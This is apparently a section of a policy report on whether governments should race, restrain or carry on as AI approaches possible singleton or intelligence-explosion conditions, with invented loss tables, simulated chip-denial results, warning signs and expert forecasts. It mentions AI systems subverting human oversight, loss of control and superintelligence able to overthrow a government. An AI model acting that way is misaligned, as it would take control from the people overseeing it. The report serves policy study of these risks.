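### Comparing three policies

Suppose a government wants several independent powers to survive, but would rather control the world itself than be controlled by a rival. It can race for control, agree with its rivals on limits that each side can verify, or continue ordinary competition. The losses below are invented, on a scale from 0 (the best possible outcome) to 100 (the worst).

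| Policy | Default condition | Investment condition | Infeasible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Restrain and verify | 55 | 10 | 15 |
| Carry on | 90 | 25 | 0 |

In the default condition, carrying on is disastrous because somebody else will probably take control. Racing gives the government a chance of winning, though it might lose or build an AI it can't control. Restraint does worse than racing because an agreement could fail while a rival is close to control. In the investment condition, racing is the worst choice because it starts a contest that might not otherwise happen. If a singleton is infeasible, carrying on does no harm, restraint delays some of AI's benefits, and racing wastes money and risks war.

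To compare the policies, the government multiplies each loss by the probability of that condition and adds up the results. In these examples, the investment condition always has a 20% chance:

| Chance of default / investment / infeasible | Race | Restrain and verify | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% / 70% | 37 | 18 | **14** |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 40 | **30** | 41 |
| 80% / 20% / 0% | **44** | 46 | 77 |

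Carrying on is best if the default condition has less than an 18% chance of holding, racing is best if the chance is above 73%, and restraint is best in between. The range for restraint is wide partly because inspection is assumed to work fairly well.

If agreements failed more often, raising restraint's loss in the default condition from 55 to 75, restraint would be best only when the probability of that condition was between 30% and 44%. The reliability of verification can therefore matter as much as the probability of the default condition.

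Better information would also help. With the 40% / 20% / 40% beliefs, the best policy has an expected loss of 30. If a government could learn the condition before choosing whether to race, restrain or carry on, its expected loss would fall to 18.

Barnett and Scher make a similar comparison with real policies, but they rate each policy's risks once instead of separately for each condition:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
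|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A halt is rated at least as safe as every alternative on all four risks, so a government relying on these ratings wouldn't need to know the condition to choose one. But the ratings seem to describe a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list the difficulty of achieving a halt as a separate drawback, along with slower benefits from AI.

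### How a policy can change the condition

A race can make a singleton feasible when it wasn't before, because it reduces the resources needed for the next attempt and makes rivals who fear being ruled willing to sacrifice more for control. Suppose the government starts with the 10% / 20% / 70% beliefs, but racing would turn half of the infeasible cases into investment cases. The expected loss from racing then rises from 37 to 47.5.

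A national project that merged competing companies could also bring the default condition closer by giving one organisation a longer lead. Verification has the opposite effect because it makes a secret attempt harder. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

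Carrying on as now may not remain an option either. Barnett and Scher expect governments to intervene more as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. They recommend building the ability to halt AI development, which they call an "off switch". This would suit a government that doesn't know which condition holds, because countries can build it before deciding whether to use it.

### What late intervention achieves in RAND's model

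Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still respond after falling well behind. For every simulated run that reached a hundredfold income gap, Sytsma went back to when the leader's income first reached five times the follower's. The follower then intervened and kept the policy in place until year 20.

One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to turn income into more hardware. Its strong version cuts learning from use (β) and reinvestment (μ) by 30% each, lowers λx by 0.06 and λh by 0.03, and makes hardware shortages more damaging. The other policy, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its strong version cuts β by 15% and the effect of better technology on deployment (ρ) by 30%, and lowers λz by 0.03.

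The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20:

| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When the policies failed, they delayed the hundredfold gap only briefly. Even strong denial delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion, compared with 6.9 years without one.

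The runs with an explosion diverge because λx is positive, and containment doesn't change λx. Strong denial lowers it by 0.06, which makes it negative only if it started below 0.06. That is 12% of the range from 0 to 0.5, close to the 11.5% of runs in which strong denial worked. The low success rate therefore largely reflects how much Sytsma assumed denial could slow the leader's research, and a policy that slowed it more would work in more runs.

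Without an explosion, the leader depends on learning from use and on buying more hardware, and denial weakens both. In Sytsma's flywheel case with scarce hardware, strong denial cuts the gaps' eventual growth rate from 15% a year to about 0.6%. Strong containment cuts it only to 13%, because the parameters it changes, ρ and λz, have no effect on the technology gap once hardware limits deployment.

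The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs and depends on the assumption that the follower can impose the policy without cost or retaliation. A country with a fifth of the leader's income might be unable to do that unless it controlled an essential supplier, as the Netherlands does with ASML.

#### Why earlier action works better

The same policy has longer to work if it starts while the gap is small. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's grows by 30% a year, and a policy reduces this to 24%. If the policy started when the leader had five times the follower's income, reaching a hundredfold advantage would take 4.4 years instead of 3.5, a delay of less than a year. If it started when the leader had only 1.5 times the follower's income, reaching a hundredfold advantage would take 10.1 years instead of 8.1, a delay of two years.

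In Sytsma's simulations with an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it started early, and about half as often if it started when the gap was already fivefold. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. That conclusion fits the runs with an explosion better than those without one. In the runs without an explosion, strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and going from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

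### The risks of acting early

Sytsma tested the policies only on runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, so the simulated follower never acted against a lead that would have faded. A real government would often act against such leads. Suppose one lead in ten would become permanent, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those cases but also in 20% of the others. Out of 100 leads, the sign would appear in nine of the ten that would become permanent, but there would also be 18 false alarms. A sign that appeared in only 5% of passing leads would reduce the false alarms to four or five, but the government might have to wait years for it.

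Early action can also provoke the rival it is meant to restrain. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond to a new technology. A country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI brings its benefits gradually, but attacking becomes more attractive if AI might suddenly bring a decisive advantage. Cutting off a rival's chips could convince the rival that its opponent expects a sudden advantage, even if the opponent's lead would have faded.

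Doing nothing is also dangerous. Pruet and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have created a "false stability", in which governments put off costly preparations because experts disagree about whether those preparations are necessary.

A government can reduce both risks by preparing early and taking the more provocative steps only when the evidence is stronger. Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification tools, emergency plans and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres before an intelligence explosion begins. Sytsma similarly distinguishes being ready to act quickly from acting rashly. False alarms can still happen, but one that leads to an inspection does less harm than one that leads to a trade war.

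### Signs to watch

Several changes would help to show which condition holds:

| Sign | Condition it would favour | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Time followers take to match a release | Default if it keeps growing; investment or infeasible if it stays short | Anyone, using public tests |
| Gap between internal and public models | Default if research pays better than sales; investment if a backer accepts losses to keep models private | Developers, and auditors or governments with access |
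| Research speed-up from AI | Default if each improvement makes the next one faster; investment or infeasible if the gains level off | Developers and the auditors they admit |
| Reinvestment in chips | Default if profits let one company pull ahead; investment if a backer pays at a loss; infeasible if nobody will pay enough | Investors, chipmakers and governments |
| Restrictions on sale | Investment if they preserve a lead at the cost of profit; infeasible if followers catch up anyway | Customers, competitors and foreign governments |

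Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A developer might keep a model private because it is dangerous, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview, rather than to gain a research advantage. Still, two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named companies keeping models internal for a competitive edge in research as a key milestone. Keeping models private would be stronger evidence for the default condition if followers were also taking longer to catch up.

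Spending on chips is easier to see, but it doesn't show what the chips are for. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how much AI output a country's chips can sustain, and how long the government would need to redirect them in an emergency. A country with many chips spread among private companies might need months to redirect them to a single project.

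#### Who can see the research speed-up

The research speed-up may be the most important sign of an approaching default condition, and it is among the hardest for outsiders to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt so far to measure it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic's pace was estimated to have doubled, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4 times.

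Anthropic said it made the redactions because the evidence could help other developers move faster. Any public warning system has this problem, since publishing the evidence could speed up the progress it warns about. Confidential reports to governments would partly avoid it.

Even people with access can disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

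*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) finds that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report. It recommends that companies tell governments and auditors how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. It also recommends tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. A falling share of spending on people would suggest that AI was taking over the work, but only the pace of progress could show whether research was accelerating.

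### How far experts disagreed in late 2026

The podcaster Patel (2026) describes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* how three months of evidence changed his forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

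Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel argues that AI research is even better suited to automation than mathematics, because companies care more about whether a method works than whether anyone understands it. A system that keeps testing many ideas could therefore achieve a lot without inventing new theories. The argument is weaker for ideas that need a full-sized training run to test.

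Two weeks later, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the same question in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil doubted that better software alone could keep accelerating progress with a fixed supply of chips and little new data from outside. His median date for full automation was 2040, whereas Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027.

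In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed development.

These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, so they don't directly give the probability of a singleton. The estimates here assume that half of all intelligence explosions would create the default condition, and that the investment condition has a 20% chance, as in the policy table. Erdil's upper figure of 20% then gives the default condition a 10% chance, which favours carrying on. The bottom of Kokotajlo's range, 50%, gives it a 25% chance, which favours restraint. Weighting the two figures equally gives 17.5%, almost exactly on the boundary between the policies.

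Although their forecasts differed, Erdil and Kokotajlo both thought that governments needed a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if a safe outcome might require a treaty. Even Erdil's forecast gives a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years, and the AI Futures Project expects the technology for monitoring a treaty to take one or two years to develop.
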